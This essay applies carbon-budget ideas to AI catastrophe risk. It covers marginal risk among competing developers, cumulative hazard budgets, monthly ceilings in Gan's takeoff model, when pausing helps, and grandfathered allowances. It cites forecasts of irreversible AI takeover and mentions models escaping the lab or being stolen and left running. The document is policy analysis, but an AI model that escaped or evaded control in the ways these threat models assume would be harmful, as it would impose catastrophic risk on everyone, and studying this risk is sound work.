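A regulator can treat tonnes of CO2 from different chimneys as interchangeable, but 1% risks of catastrophe from different AI developers are not interchangeable in the same way.

The first company to reach a new capability may add much more risk than later ones, because it shows rivals that the capability is possible and gives them something to copy. The AI Futures Project expects slower progress at the US frontier to slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to steal or *distil* (train their own models on the outputs). The project acknowledges that an assessor who looks at one company's near-term risk will struggle to quantify such effects. A company that later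 releases an equally capable model may add little risk, because anyone who wanted to misuse that capability could already do so.

A commenter on the LessWrong post *marginal risk is bs* gave an example with identical developers. Each has an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and, if it builds one, a 10% chance of making it safe enough not to. The first such AI decides the outcome, because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones. The chance of catastrophe is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, with one developer, 86.4% with two, and 89.28% with three.

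The third developer therefore adds less than 3 percentage points, although it is as careless as the first. If a regulator charged each developer for the risk that its withdrawal alone would remove, each would pay for 2.88 points. Together the three would pay for 8.64 points, leaving about 81 that nobody paid for.

Switching to cumulative hazard doesn't solve this. The first developer the regulator counts adds 1.27, the second 0.72 and the third 0.24, whichever developers they are. Hazards add up at any given moment, but a developer's hazard disappears if a rival finishes first, so the amount it contributes over time depends on who else is in the race.

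The post objects to judging developers by added risk at all. Its author assumed that, with three to ten frontier developers, one developer's share might be a third to a tenth of the total, but conceded that the commenter's example shows how wrong this can be. A footnote gives two reasons why this division overstates the added risk. If two AIs both go rogue and either alone would have killed everyone, the second makes no difference. Developers also use similar technology, so their risks may share a cause.

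According to the same footnote, more developers also means more competition, which might encourage more risk-taking. Two economic models support that. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that splitting an industry's resources among more companies shifts them from safety towards speed and raises the risk of doom. Gan isolates the effect of racing by assuming that the number of companies doesn't change the industry's total hazard at a given research effort. With two companies, each devotes 11% of its computing power to making AI more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each devotes 50%, and the chance is 75%. The risk rises by 22 percentage points solely because all the companies go faster.

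The table compares these examples with two simple cases in which each developer would impose a 10% risk on its own.

| Assumption | Total risk, two developers | Total risk, three developers | Added by the third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate causes, 10% each | 19% | 27% | 8 points |
| One shared cause, 10% | 10% | 10% | nothing |
| First to arrive decides the outcome (commenter's example) | 86% | 89% | 3 points |
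| More companies race harder (Gan) | 53% | 75% | 22 points |

These rows can't all describe the same industry, and nobody knows which comes closest. A regulator asked how much risk one more developer would add could defend almost any answer from nothing to more than 20 points. The figures also start from very different levels of total risk, so their order shouldn't be read as a ranking.

### Tracing the risk to its source

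Risk is hard to divide among developers when it has a shared cause. Suppose three developers rely on the same safety method, which has a 10% chance of containing a fatal flaw. If a regulator assigns each developer a 10% risk, the total comes to almost three times the real risk, and other projects lose room in the budget that they could safely have used. If the regulator instead assigns each a third of the cumulative hazard, the total is correct only while all three keep operating. If two quit, the third still imposes the full 10% risk, so their departure frees no room for anyone else. By contrast, closing two of three identical power stations cuts the group's annual emissions by two thirds.

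Banerjee and Raju avoid part of this problem in their risk budget for a single AI system, which adds up separate limits for data, hardware and model. They limit expected harm, and expected losses add up even when they share a cause, because two losses are worse than one. But the world can end only once, so a second fatal flaw doesn't make that outcome worse.

The risk that a model adds also depends on what it is compared with, whereas a tonne of CO2 causes about the same warming regardless of how much others have emitted. According to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, some developers' safety policies measure a new model against a world without modern AI, and others against the most dangerous models already available. The same model can look dangerous by the first standard and almost harmless by the second. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*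 found that some companies allow themselves to weaken their safeguards once a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones.

If one country burns less coal, the price may fall and other countries may burn more, but inspectors can count the extra tonnes where people burn them. If one AI company slows down, its rivals may speed up or slow down in response. In Gan's model, their response depends on how large the prize for winning is compared with what each company would keep anyway. But nobody can inspect a rival's hazard and tell how much of it the rival would have imposed regardless.

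### Paying it back

If the world emits more CO2 than a 1.5°C budget allows, later generations could in principle remove the excess by growing forests, or by capturing CO2 from the air and storing it underground. This would be slow and expensive, and it would not bring back species that had died out in the meantime, but it would lower the temperature.

Suppose AI developers have a cumulative catastrophe risk budget of 5% and use 8%. If the catastrophe happens, nobody can reverse it. If it doesn't, there is no damage to repair and nothing to remove. The developers can reduce their future hazard to zero, but the plan they followed still carried an 8% risk.

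Future risks are different, because people can still reduce them. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* suggests that a superintelligent AI might prevent all further existential risks, and that delaying it would leave humanity exposed for longer to asteroids and other dangers. A developer might therefore ask for credit against its budget, arguing that its AI would make the rest of the century safer. The benefit could be real, and a planner concerned with total risk from all causes should credit it. But it would arrive only if the AI turned out to be safe, so it could do nothing for a world that had already lost control of the AI.

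## How should the total be spread over time?

The carbon budget for an even chance of staying below 2°C is 1,050 billion tonnes. At the 2025 rate, countries would use it up in 25 years and then have to stop emitting overnight. If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, starting at once, the same budget would last 50 years, because emissions would average half their starting level.

Waiting makes the line steeper. Ten more years of emissions at the current rate would leave 630 billion tonnes, enough for a 30-year decline to zero. Countries would have to reach zero in 2066 instead of 2076, a year earlier for each year of waiting.

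A government with a cumulative hazard budget for AI could choose between a flat path and a falling one in the same way. But the hazard of AI models in 2030, unlike the harm from a tonne of CO2 emitted that year, depends on how capable developers made their models in 2029 and how much they learned about making them safe. Timing therefore changes how much of the budget developers need, as well as when they use it.

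### Banking and borrowing

Most schemes that divide a carbon budget into annual allowances let holders move some of their allowance between years. *Banking* means saving unused allowance for later, and *borrowing* means using a later year's allowance early. Germany's 2019 Climate Change Act did both automatically. If a sector such as transport emitted more than its allowance, the government deducted the excess evenly from the sector's remaining allowances up to the next target year. If the sector emitted less, the government added the unused allowance in the same way.

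A government that borrows from its future risk budget may not make the later reductions. A minister who borrows in 2027 leaves them to whoever holds the job in 2030, and that person can say the target was unrealistic.

Banking unused allowance would be useful for AI, since the danger probably rises as models improve. Suppose each developer has a monthly allowance of 0.01 of cumulative hazard. A developer that uses 0.002 in January could use 0.018 in February, and the probability of catastrophe over the two months would be the same as if it had used 0.01 in each.

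Borrowing is much harder to defend. A developer that uses next year's allowance now is promising that next year's models will be safer than this year's. If it breaks the promise, the world has taken more risk than it agreed to.

### The German ruling on using the budget early

Germany's Federal Climate Change Act required the country to cut greenhouse gas emissions to at least 55% below their 1990 level by 2030, and set annual allowances up to that year. Several groups challenged it, including people living on German islands or near the coast, some of them minors (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021). In March 2021, the Federal Constitutional Court found that the targets and allowances were incompatible with fundamental rights because they lacked sufficient detail on cuts from 2031 onwards, according to its press release, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially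 successful* (2021).

The court based its argument on a national carbon budget. The government's environmental advisers had estimated that Germany could emit 6.7 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020, as its share of a global budget for a two-thirds chance of keeping warming below 1.75°C. The Act's allowances up to 2030 would leave less than 1 billion tonnes. Nearly everything people do still involves some CO2, so later governments might have to restrict nearly every activity, as *Climate Protection Order of the Federal Constitutional Court of Germany* explains. The court said that the provisions "irreversibly offload major emission reduction burdens onto periods after 2030", as quoted in Clean Energy Wire's *German top court finds key climate legislation insufficient*.

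The ruling was mostly about young people who were already alive, rather than future generations. Bodle and Sina (2021), in *The German Federal Constitutional Court's decision on the Climate Change Act*, stress that the constitutional right to life, which obliges the state to protect people from climate change, belongs to people alive now, for as long as they live. The complainants won because their own freedom in the 2030s was at stake.

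The court also left the 2030 target standing. One group of complainants had used Germany's share of the world's population to calculate a budget of 3.465 billion tonnes, about half the advisers' figure. Under that smaller budget, the allowances up to 2030 were already far too large. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* argues that uncertainty about the size of the budget kept the court from requiring faster cuts, and that the court could have narrowed the uncertainty without overstepping its role. After the ruling, parliament went further than the court had asked, with a 65% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2045.

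Someone could similarly complain that today's AI developers are using up the acceptable risk and leaving none for people who want to build something useful in 2040. This complaint is weaker than the carbon version because people in 2040 could vote for a new risk allowance, though a vote could not remove the hazard of a stolen model that nobody can switch off. A ten-year-old today has the more basic complaint that the risk might kill them before they are old enough to have a say in it.

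### Overshoot and carbon debt

Suppose countries had started at the beginning of 2026 to cut emissions in a straight line to zero by 2050. They would emit about 504 billion tonnes, 374 billion more than the 1.5°C budget, and warming would peak at nearly 1.7°C. To get back to 1.5°C, later generations would have to remove those 374 billion tonnes from the air, or 7.5 billion tonnes a year for 50 years. People currently remove about 2 billion tonnes a year, almost all of it by growing forests.

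This is *overshoot*, which amounts to borrowing from a later period of planned net-negative emissions. *Operationalizing the Net-Negative Carbon Economy* (Bednar et al., 2021) proposed treating it as a real debt. A company that emits beyond the budget would take on an obligation to remove the same amount later, and would pay interest until it did. The interest would cover the risk of default and make borrowing expensive enough that companies would cut emissions sooner.

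*Using Net-Zero Carbon Debt to Track Climate Overshoot Responsibility* (Pelz et al., 2025) applies the idea to countries and regions. A region's debt is the amount by which its emissions until it reaches net zero exceed its fair share of the 1.5°C budget. The size of the debt depends on what counts as a fair share.

A developer that borrowed catastrophe risk from next year could offer interest by lowering next year's hazard by more than it borrowed. But the benefit would come only if no catastrophe happened first, as with credit for making the rest of the century safer.

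### What 1% a month adds up to

The AI Futures Project derives its example limit of 1% a month from a target for the whole *takeoff*, the 18 months that developers would need at full speed to get from automated software engineering to AI that beats top human experts. In the example, outside assessors estimate a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover during a full-speed takeoff. They think that by limiting each company's risk, the US could reduce this to around 40% and still stay ahead of China. The project says that with three frontier companies, this means an average of roughly 1% per company per month.

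The arithmetic is right for an 18-month takeoff. Three companies, each at 0.01 a month, add up to a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or about a 42% chance of catastrophe. But the limit is supposed to slow the companies down. The project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the US halted, so the US might stretch the takeoff to 30 months. At the same monthly rate, the cumulative hazard would then be 0.90, or about a 59% chance.

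| Length of takeoff | Total risk if three companies each add 1% a month | Monthly average per company that keeps the total to 40% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 30% | 1.4% |
| 18 months | 42% | 0.95% |
| 30 months | 59% | 0.57% |
| 5 years | 83% | 0.28% |

After 46 months at this rate, the three companies would have imposed as much risk as the full-speed race that the rule was meant to prevent. A fourth company would raise the total risk over 18 months from 42% to 51%. So a monthly ceiling becomes a budget only if someone also sets an end date and the number of companies.

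(The project says the 1% is an average and expects less danger early in the takeoff than late, so it would set the maximum for any one month higher. It also calls the threshold "enormously high" compared with the limits in aviation.)

### Where the danger falls in Gan's model

Gan builds an economic model around this example. One lab stands for the whole industry. At full speed, it gives 50% of its computing power, or *compute*, to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, and better models speed up the research that produces the next ones. Capability, F, runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end.

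The hazard at any moment is

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard of a model with capability F, and the second is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger model.

S is the stock of safety knowledge, which grows with safety research and reduces both kinds of hazard by the same proportion. In the basic version of the model, this knowledge never goes out of date, so lessons from a weak AI still protect against a strong one. A month of research at the usual 5% share of compute removes 8.3% of all later hazard. Devoting all compute to safety, 20 times the usual amount, makes learning only 2.7 times as fast, because half of the learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half has diminishing returns.

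At full speed, the lab progresses slowly for a year, then covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard therefore falls in those months. Gan assumes that the upper half of the range carries that share of the hazard, and the model adds how little time the lab spends there.

A flat monthly allowance fits such a path badly. Three companies allowed 0.01 a month each could use about 0.45 of cumulative hazard in the first 15 months, but at full speed they use only 0.35. Even if they could save the unused allowance for later, they would exhaust it in the seventeenth month, with more than a third of the capability range still ahead of them.

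### What a monthly ceiling guarantees

Gan's ceiling is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% a month per company. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling, so the lab has to halve it 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all compute on safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab needs at least 17.2 months. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 that a rival would need to catch up.

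That seems comfortable, but it depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan estimated this productivity by fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgment that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If the true productivity is less than 57% of Gan's estimate, no plan can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

Gan's main plan is to learn first and develop later. For a year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and does not advance capability. Then it follows the full-speed path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only 12.5% of it, and the lab puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe is 2% if the productivity of safety research matches the fitted figure, and 8% if it is 69% of that figure, the lowest level at which the plan can stay within the ceiling. Customers get nothing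 for two and a half years.

The ceiling alone would allow a much higher risk than the simulated one. A lab that stayed at exactly 0.0492 a month for 30 months would comply with the rule throughout, but its cumulative hazard would be 1.476, which means a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly worse than in the unregulated race. The simulated risk is lower only because the learn-first plan stays well below the ceiling until near the end.

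Gan remarks that a budget of cumulative hazard would bound the probability directly. An 8% budget, for example, is a cumulative hazard of 0.083, which a lab at the ceiling would use up in less than two months. But such a budget would have the same problem with the deadline, because writing the limit as a total doesn't help if safety research can't make the final model safe enough in 30 months.

With a budget but no ceiling, a lab that had been careful for two years could use its entire 8% on one reckless training run. Halting development wouldn't keep the lab within its budget either, because state hazard would continue. In month 15 of the full-speed path, halfway up the capability range, that hazard is about 0.053 a month, enough to use up a 5% budget in a month. The lab would have to switch the model off or reserve part of the budget for running it. A regulator would probably want both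 a ceiling and a budget.

### When delay saves budget and when it uses more

Pausing development for a month has a benefit and a cost. In the simplest version of Gan's model, where the lab later resumes exactly the path it left, the cumulative hazard saved by a short pause is roughly

m × A − w

per month. Here m is the safety knowledge gained in a month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the state hazard of the model that the lab keeps running while it waits.

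At the start of the takeoff, the hazard still ahead (A) is 1.386, and a month of waiting with the current model adds only 0.002 (w). A month of research at the usual rate cuts the hazard ahead by 8.6% (m = 0.086), so a one-month pause reduces cumulative hazard by a net 0.117. By month 15.9, the current model is more dangerous and less hazard lies ahead for new knowledge to reduce, so another month of waiting adds more risk than it removes.

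If safety research achieves nothing, then m is zero and waiting on these terms only does harm. Gan tests several of the AI Futures Project's proposals under that assumption. Reserving minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research slows capability research throughout and raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies do their AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows the lab most when its models are most dangerous.

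A 12-month pause at the beginning lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the lab afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level. This result depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, the faster progress after a pause could increase the risk. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about international agreements, which could leave a large stock of idle chips for everyone to use at once if the agreement collapsed.

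### The case for speed

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a more general argument against delay. Suppose the hazard depends only on the level of technology, A. You can then add up the cumulative hazard by level of technology instead of by date:

H = ∫ [hazard at level A ÷ speed at level A] dA

If people move through every level twice as fast, they spend half as long at each and bear half the risk. If they stop for good at any level where the hazard is above zero, a catastrophe is certain to happen eventually. The paper gives the example of a disaster that sets the world back to 1924. Life might be safer for a while, but people would then have to get through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

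Wealth strengthens the argument because a richer society has more to lose and can more easily afford safety. It may therefore choose to reduce the hazard even though its technology is more dangerous. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

Their argument is about state hazard and doesn't apply to every kind of step hazard. If each new technology carries a fixed, one-time risk, developing them all sooner doesn't change the total risk, but never developing them avoids it.

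It also assumes that everything relevant to safety speeds up together, and the paper gives a counterexample. Suppose the hazard is multiplied by the level of technology and divided by (1 + t)², where t is time, because safety measures improve with calendar time. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard over all time is 2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the cumulative hazard has no limit and the chance of surviving forever is zero.

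The disagreement about pausing AI is largely about where safety comes from. Slowing capability delays safety if safety comes mainly from more capable technology, but it helps if safety comes from researchers who need time to catch up. In Gan's model, safety comes from time and dedicated compute, which is a large part of why an early pause looks so good there.

Developers can also reduce the risk without delaying any capability, by taking extra compute for safety from their customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% if customers give up 11.5% of the value of their services during the takeoff.

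### Pausing early or late

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) also favours a pause, but a short one near the end. He asks what would be best for people alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and a safe superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. He compares launching one to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy unless it has more than a 97% chance of killing everyone.

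That model leaves out the option of waiting until the launch is safer. A person with 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any one year. For that person, waiting a year is worth it if safety work would cut the launch risk from 20% to 15%, but not if it would cut the risk from 5% to 4%. Someone trying to stay within a catastrophe budget would wait in both cases, because ordinary deaths don't count against the budget. Ignoring those deaths is a limitation of such budgets. Bostrom's waiting times do take them into account, which makes them poor evidence about how to minimise catastrophe risk.

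He summarises his policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", and his reason for pausing late is still relevant. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, when researchers can study it directly instead of guessing from weaker models. He expects returns to diminish after a few weeks or months of rapid progress and perhaps another good year. Under a wide range of assumptions, he finds that the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years.

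Gan checks how far this could change the result. With the basic assumptions, a 12-month pause works best at the start, where it cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, and half of what people learn at the start is useless by the end, the best time moves to month 9. But pausing then still leaves a 27% risk, only slightly less than the 30% from pausing immediately.

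The two models also differ in what happens during the pause. Gan's lab keeps operating its latest model, which is why a pause in the last two months backfires. Bostrom's developers have a system that they haven't yet released at scale. If they can study it in isolation, its state hazard might be low enough to make a late pause safe. If it can escape from the laboratory, Gan's model applies.

### How long must the budget last?

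All of this depends on the period the budget covers. *What is existential security* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who argued in *The Precipice* (2020) for the longest possible period, a "strict risk budget over our entire future". If humanity got the risk of existential catastrophe down to 1% a century and kept it there, it would last about 100 more centuries on average. If it instead cut the risk by a tenth every century, from 1% to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, it would have a better than 90% chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

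Ord's falling risks add up to a cumulative hazard of about 0.1 however many centuries pass, while the sum of a constant 1% risk eventually exceeds any limit. A fixed budget with no end date therefore requires the hazard to fall fast enough that its sum stays finite. If the risk were 1% in the first century, 1/2% in the second, 1/3% in the third and so on, it would fall forever, but its sum would still grow without limit.

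(This last example matters more to mathematicians than to anyone else. The total risk would take about 10³⁰ centuries to reach 50%.)

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a model in which the danger from AI rises with economic growth but never goes above a fixed bound. Even this danger would eventually exhaust any fixed budget, so levelling off isn't enough either.

If the budget has an end date, the hazard doesn't have to keep falling. *What is existential security* points out that a constant risk of 1 in 100 trillion a year would add up to only about 1% over a trillion years. The German court's approach would suggest a much shorter period, the lifetimes of people alive today. To keep the risk to 5% over 80 years, all developers together would have to hold the hazard to an average of about 0.06% a year, which is less than the AI Futures Project's example allows every two days.

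Gan's baseline covers only the takeoff. It assumes that the danger ends when the lab finishes its final model, perhaps because an AI that is still under control at that point can help to align its successors. If that assumption is wrong, the total risk can be much higher. In the case where the learn-first plan leaves an 8% risk, the final model has a state hazard of about 0.025 a month on the plan's last day. If the model stays in use and safety research goes back to its usual 5% of compute, the hazard shrinks by about 6% a month. The hazard after the takeoff then has a finite sum of 0.41, which raises the total risk from 8% to 39%. If safety research is as productive as Gan's fitted figure, the same calculation raises the risk from 2% to only about 5%.

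A developer whose budget covered only the takeoff would have little reason to care which of these cases it was in. It could finish a dangerous model on the last day of the period, and the later hazard would not count against its budget. A regulator could prevent this by deducting from the budget, before the period ends, the expected future hazard of every model that the developer leaves running.

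## Should those already creating the risk keep the largest shares?

Whoever sets a total must divide it among parties as well as over time. The simplest rule, *grandfathering*, gives each party a share in proportion to its recent emissions, and many climate schemes have partly relied on it. Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, trace the term to laws that undermined equal voting rights in the United States after the Civil War. Some of those laws excused a man from a literacy test if his grandfather had been able to vote, which helped almost no Black men.

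A hypothetical world has three countries, which together emit 40 billion tonnes of CO2 a year. They have agreed to emit no more than 130 billion tonnes in total, the current budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and to share that budget in proportion to their current emissions.

| Country | Emissions per year (billion tonnes) | Population | Share of the budget (billion tonnes) | Share per person |
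| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 20 | 1 billion | 65 | 65 tonnes |
| B | 15 | 3 billion | 48.75 | 16 tonnes |
| C | 5 | 4 billion | 16.25 | 4 tonnes |

At current rates, all three would use up their shares on the same day, after three and a quarter years. They could instead cut emissions in a straight line to zero over six and a half years. The rule gives each person in C about four tonnes for all time, which the average person in A emits in under eleven weeks, though it looks even-handed because everyone makes the same percentage cut.

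Past emissions increase a country's share of future emissions under grandfathering but reduce it under historical responsibility. People sometimes confuse the two because both depend on past emissions. Historical responsibility counts everything a country has emitted since it industrialised. Suppose country A built its first coal plants in 1880 and country B built most of its plants after 1995. B now emits three quarters as much as A, so grandfathering gives it three quarters of A's share. B's total since 1880 might be only a quarter of A's, so historical responsibility would give it a much larger share than grandfathering does.

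The result also depends on which year counts as recent. Ten years ago, A might have emitted 21 billion tonnes, B 10 billion and C 4 billion. Using that year would raise A's share to 78 billion tonnes and reduce B's to 37 billion. Knight (2012), in *What is grandfathering?*, objects that no single year has any moral significance. If a cold country had a mild winter in the chosen year, its allowance would be too small for normal winters afterwards. Knight would use average emissions per year of people's lives.

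### Grandfathering in practice

The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set each rich country's limit as a percentage of its own emissions in 1990. According to Knight, most had to cut to 92% of that level, while Iceland could go up to 110% and Australia to 108%. Poor countries had no limits. Knight calls this *moderate* grandfathering, in which past emissions are one reason among several for a larger share. In the *strong* version, which gives A its 65 billion tonnes, past emissions alone determine the shares.

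The European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations and factories to hold one allowance for each tonne they emit. At first, governments had to give companies at least 95% of the allowances free. Companies now buy about 57% at auction and get the rest free.

A factory's free allowances used to be based simply on its own past emissions. They now depend on how much it has been producing and on a benchmark, usually the average emissions per tonne of product at the cleanest 10% of comparable plants (López Hernández 2026, *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system*). Suppose two plants each make a million tonnes of a product whose benchmark is one tonne of CO2 per tonne, and one emits a million tonnes while the other emits 1.6 million. Each gets a million free allowances, so the dirtier plant has to buy 600,000 more. Under plain grandfathering, the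 dirtier plant would have received 60% more free allowances than the cleaner one.

The EU gives allowances away because it fears *carbon leakage*, in which companies move to countries with weaker rules and go on emitting there. It has found free allowances hard to withdraw. Those for steel, cement and a few other industries were due to end in 2034, as a border charge on imports replaced them as the protection against leakage. In July 2026 the European Commission proposed continuing them until 2038 for companies that plan to invest in cutting emissions, according to Dwyer (2026), in *Q&A*. One campaigner said the proposal "rewards delay".

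In November, when the EU's emissions trading scheme was 21 years old, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to give energy-intensive industries about 121 million extra free allowances between 2026 and 2030, according to The Brussels Times' *EU strikes carbon deal giving energy-intensive sectors millions in free allowances* (2026). Before the deal, the Commission already expected free allowances to cover about 75% of industry's emissions on average, according to Agence Europe's *ETS*.

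Grandfathering can also enter a calculation without anyone defending it. A 2017 study of fair ways to divide emissions suggested that the EU's climate pledge was more equitable than India's or China's. Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018), in *Comment on cascading biases against poorer countries*, pointed out that one of the study's five approaches to equity was grandfathering with a different label. It gave each American nine times the emissions allowance of each Indian, and each EU resident four times. Two other approaches started from current emissions and moved only gradually to the principle they were supposed to represent. Kartha and colleagues estimated that this transition grandfathered nearly half of the remaining budget.

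Even temporary grandfathering can govern a large part of a carbon budget, because emissions are highest at the start. Suppose global emissions fall in a straight line to zero over 30 years, and countries' shares move steadily from grandfathering to some fairer rule over the first 15. Grandfathering would still determine how about 42% of the 30-year total is divided.

Robiou du Pont, who led the criticised study, has since examined this problem with Dekker and colleagues. *Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (2025) finds that paths starting from current emissions reward past inaction, and do so more with each update. If a country ignores a "fair" path that starts in 2015, the 2020 version starts from its still-high emissions and requires less of it by 2030.

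If fairness rules apply immediately, the United States, Canada and Australia get allowances below zero before 2035. No country could cut its own emissions that fast, but these three could pay for cuts elsewhere. A country's fair share therefore doesn't have to start at a level it can reach at home.

### Arguments for letting emitters keep their shares

The philosopher Simon Caney wrote in 2009 that he knew of no moral or political philosopher who defended grandfathering. He argued that applying it worldwide would stop poor countries from developing enough to meet their people's basic needs. Country C, for example, could not build many hospitals or power lines with four tonnes per person.

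Some people defend letting the largest emitters keep the largest shares as a concession needed to reach an agreement. A emits half of the world's CO2 and could use up the whole budget in six and a half years, so B and C may prefer a bad deal with A to no deal. Bovens (2011), in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights*, compares this to making concessions to the Mafia. Agreeing to a demand may be right even if the demand is unfair.

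Bovens also makes a moral case, based on the philosopher John Locke's account of property. On this account, people may fence off common land if they leave "enough and as good" for everyone else and take no more than they can use. When land becomes scarce, the fencing stops, but people keep the plots they have, even though some are larger than others.

Bovens treats the atmosphere's capacity to absorb CO2 in the same way. The first steam engine in England made nobody in Tuvalu worse off. Early emitters invested in factories while there was still plenty of capacity, and Bovens thinks this gave them some claim to go on using it. He compares the atmosphere to a lake where people have bought boats of different sizes. When the lake gets crowded, the authorities license only the existing boats, so newcomers have to buy a licence from someone else. Bovens sees very little wrong with that.

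Bovens doesn't think rich countries can keep their shares forever, however. A country that misses out on industry stays poor, which is a much greater loss than missing out on boating. Claims also weaken over generations, because someone who inherits a well did not dig it. And emissions made after the spare capacity ran out never established a claim, even if nobody knew then that it had run out. He concludes that shares should start unequal and steadily converge, and that rich countries should help pay for cuts in poorer ones.

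Knight rejects the argument from first use, because people born after the commons closed never had a chance to claim anything. Knight instead defends larger shares for high emitters by appealing to the hardship of cutting back. Suppose two equally well-off people emit 6 and 3 tonnes and must cut to a combined 5 tonnes. If each already has 2 tonnes, the fifth probably does the high emitter more good, because without it the high emitter must cut by two thirds and the low emitter by only one third.

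This supports a larger share for the high emitter, but not one twice as large, because heavy users usually have more waste to cut. In 2008 the average American emitted 18 tonnes of CO2 and the average French person 5.9. On Knight's view, Americans should get somewhat more than the French, at least for a while. The argument gives little support to A's claim against C, because Knight puts basic needs first and then gives more to countries with lower incomes.

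It also assumes that nobody can trade. Robiou du Pont and colleagues reply that if a rich country can pay for cheaper cuts abroad, the high cost of cutting at home no longer justifies giving it a larger share.

### Dividing a 5% risk by present hazard

Suppose governments limit the total probability of an AI catastrophe to 5%, a cumulative hazard of 0.051. Three developers, X, Y and Z, together impose a hazard of 0.01 a month, and governments grandfather the budget.

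| Developer | Share of present hazard | Hazard per month | Share of the budget (H) | Probability of catastrophe it may cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X | 60% | 0.006 | 0.031 | 3.0% |
| Y | 30% | 0.003 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| Z | 10% | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.5% |

As with the countries, all three would run out together, in this case after about five months.

*Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation*, an unsigned web page that applies carbon rules to AI, considers a similar scheme and objects that it rewards incumbents. In its example, each organisation's share of the risk budget depends on how much AI computing power it has deployed, which at least measures the size of its business. Basing shares on how much risk each organisation already creates also rewards carelessness.

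Suppose X and Z run equally capable models for the same number of customers. X's hazard is six times as high because Z has spent two years on security and testing and X has not. Grandfathering gives X six times Z's share of the budget. Z must then make the same percentage cuts as X, although it has already taken the easy precautions. If Z had known about the rule in advance, it would have had a reason to delay its security and testing work.

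A regulator could set allowances with a benchmark, as the EU does. Each developer's allowance would equal the amount of useful work its models do multiplied by the hazard per unit of work at the safest developers. X and Z would then get equal allowances. But the work of AI models has no common unit comparable to a tonne of ammonia, which is much the same from any factory. The formula also fails when the danger comes from training a new model, because a model without customers has not yet done any useful work to count.

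The moral arguments for grandfathering are weaker here than they are for carbon. Bovens's argument would protect only a share that a developer acquired while its activities were harmless. That may cover the language models of 2019, as it would the first steam engines, but it does little for X if most of X's present hazard comes from models it built after the danger was clear. Locke's rule against waste also weakens X's claim, to the extent that X could easily have removed some of its risk.

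Knight's argument depends on high emitters needing their emissions. A commuter with a petrol car and no bus, for example, cannot cut emissions this year and still get to work. X's customers may well need its models, and switching them off overnight could do real harm, but X could make the service safer while still providing it.

The argument from political acceptance applies much better to AI risk. X alone could use up the budget in eight and a half months, so an agreement without X would do little to limit the risk. X might also threaten to move abroad, as steelmakers do. Governments may have to offer it a large share at first, but they should expect trouble taking it back, given how often the EU has postponed the end of free allowances.

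### What happens to entrants

A developer that doesn't exist yet has no hazard, so grandfathering gives it nothing. Suppose a new company, W, could offer the same service as X with a twentieth of the hazard. W could not start unless X, Y or Z gave up some of their allowance or governments had kept a reserve. The world would be safer if W replaced X, but grandfathering makes it harder for W to compete.

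The US Clean Air Act requires costly sulphur dioxide controls on new coal boilers but not on existing ones, which gives owners a reason to keep old boilers running instead of building cleaner ones. *Still your grandfather's boiler* (Bialek, Gregory and colleagues, 2022) studies how this difference has affected boilers' use, retirement and emissions. An AI rule that was strict only with newcomers could similarly keep old, badly secured models in service.

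Keeping entrants out might still reduce the total risk, since in Gan's model an extra company makes all of them race harder. That is a reason to limit the number of developers, but it isn't a basis for choosing which ones should stay. If there is room for only three, governments could choose the three safest.

### Raising the baseline

If developers know that their shares will depend on their hazard in 2027, they have a reason to be more dangerous that year. If Z doubled its hazard from 0.001 to 0.002 a month, its share of the total would rise from 10% to 18%, and its allowance from 0.0051 to 0.0093. Z would gain 0.0042 of allowance by imposing an extra 0.012 of hazard on the world during the year, nearly three times as much.

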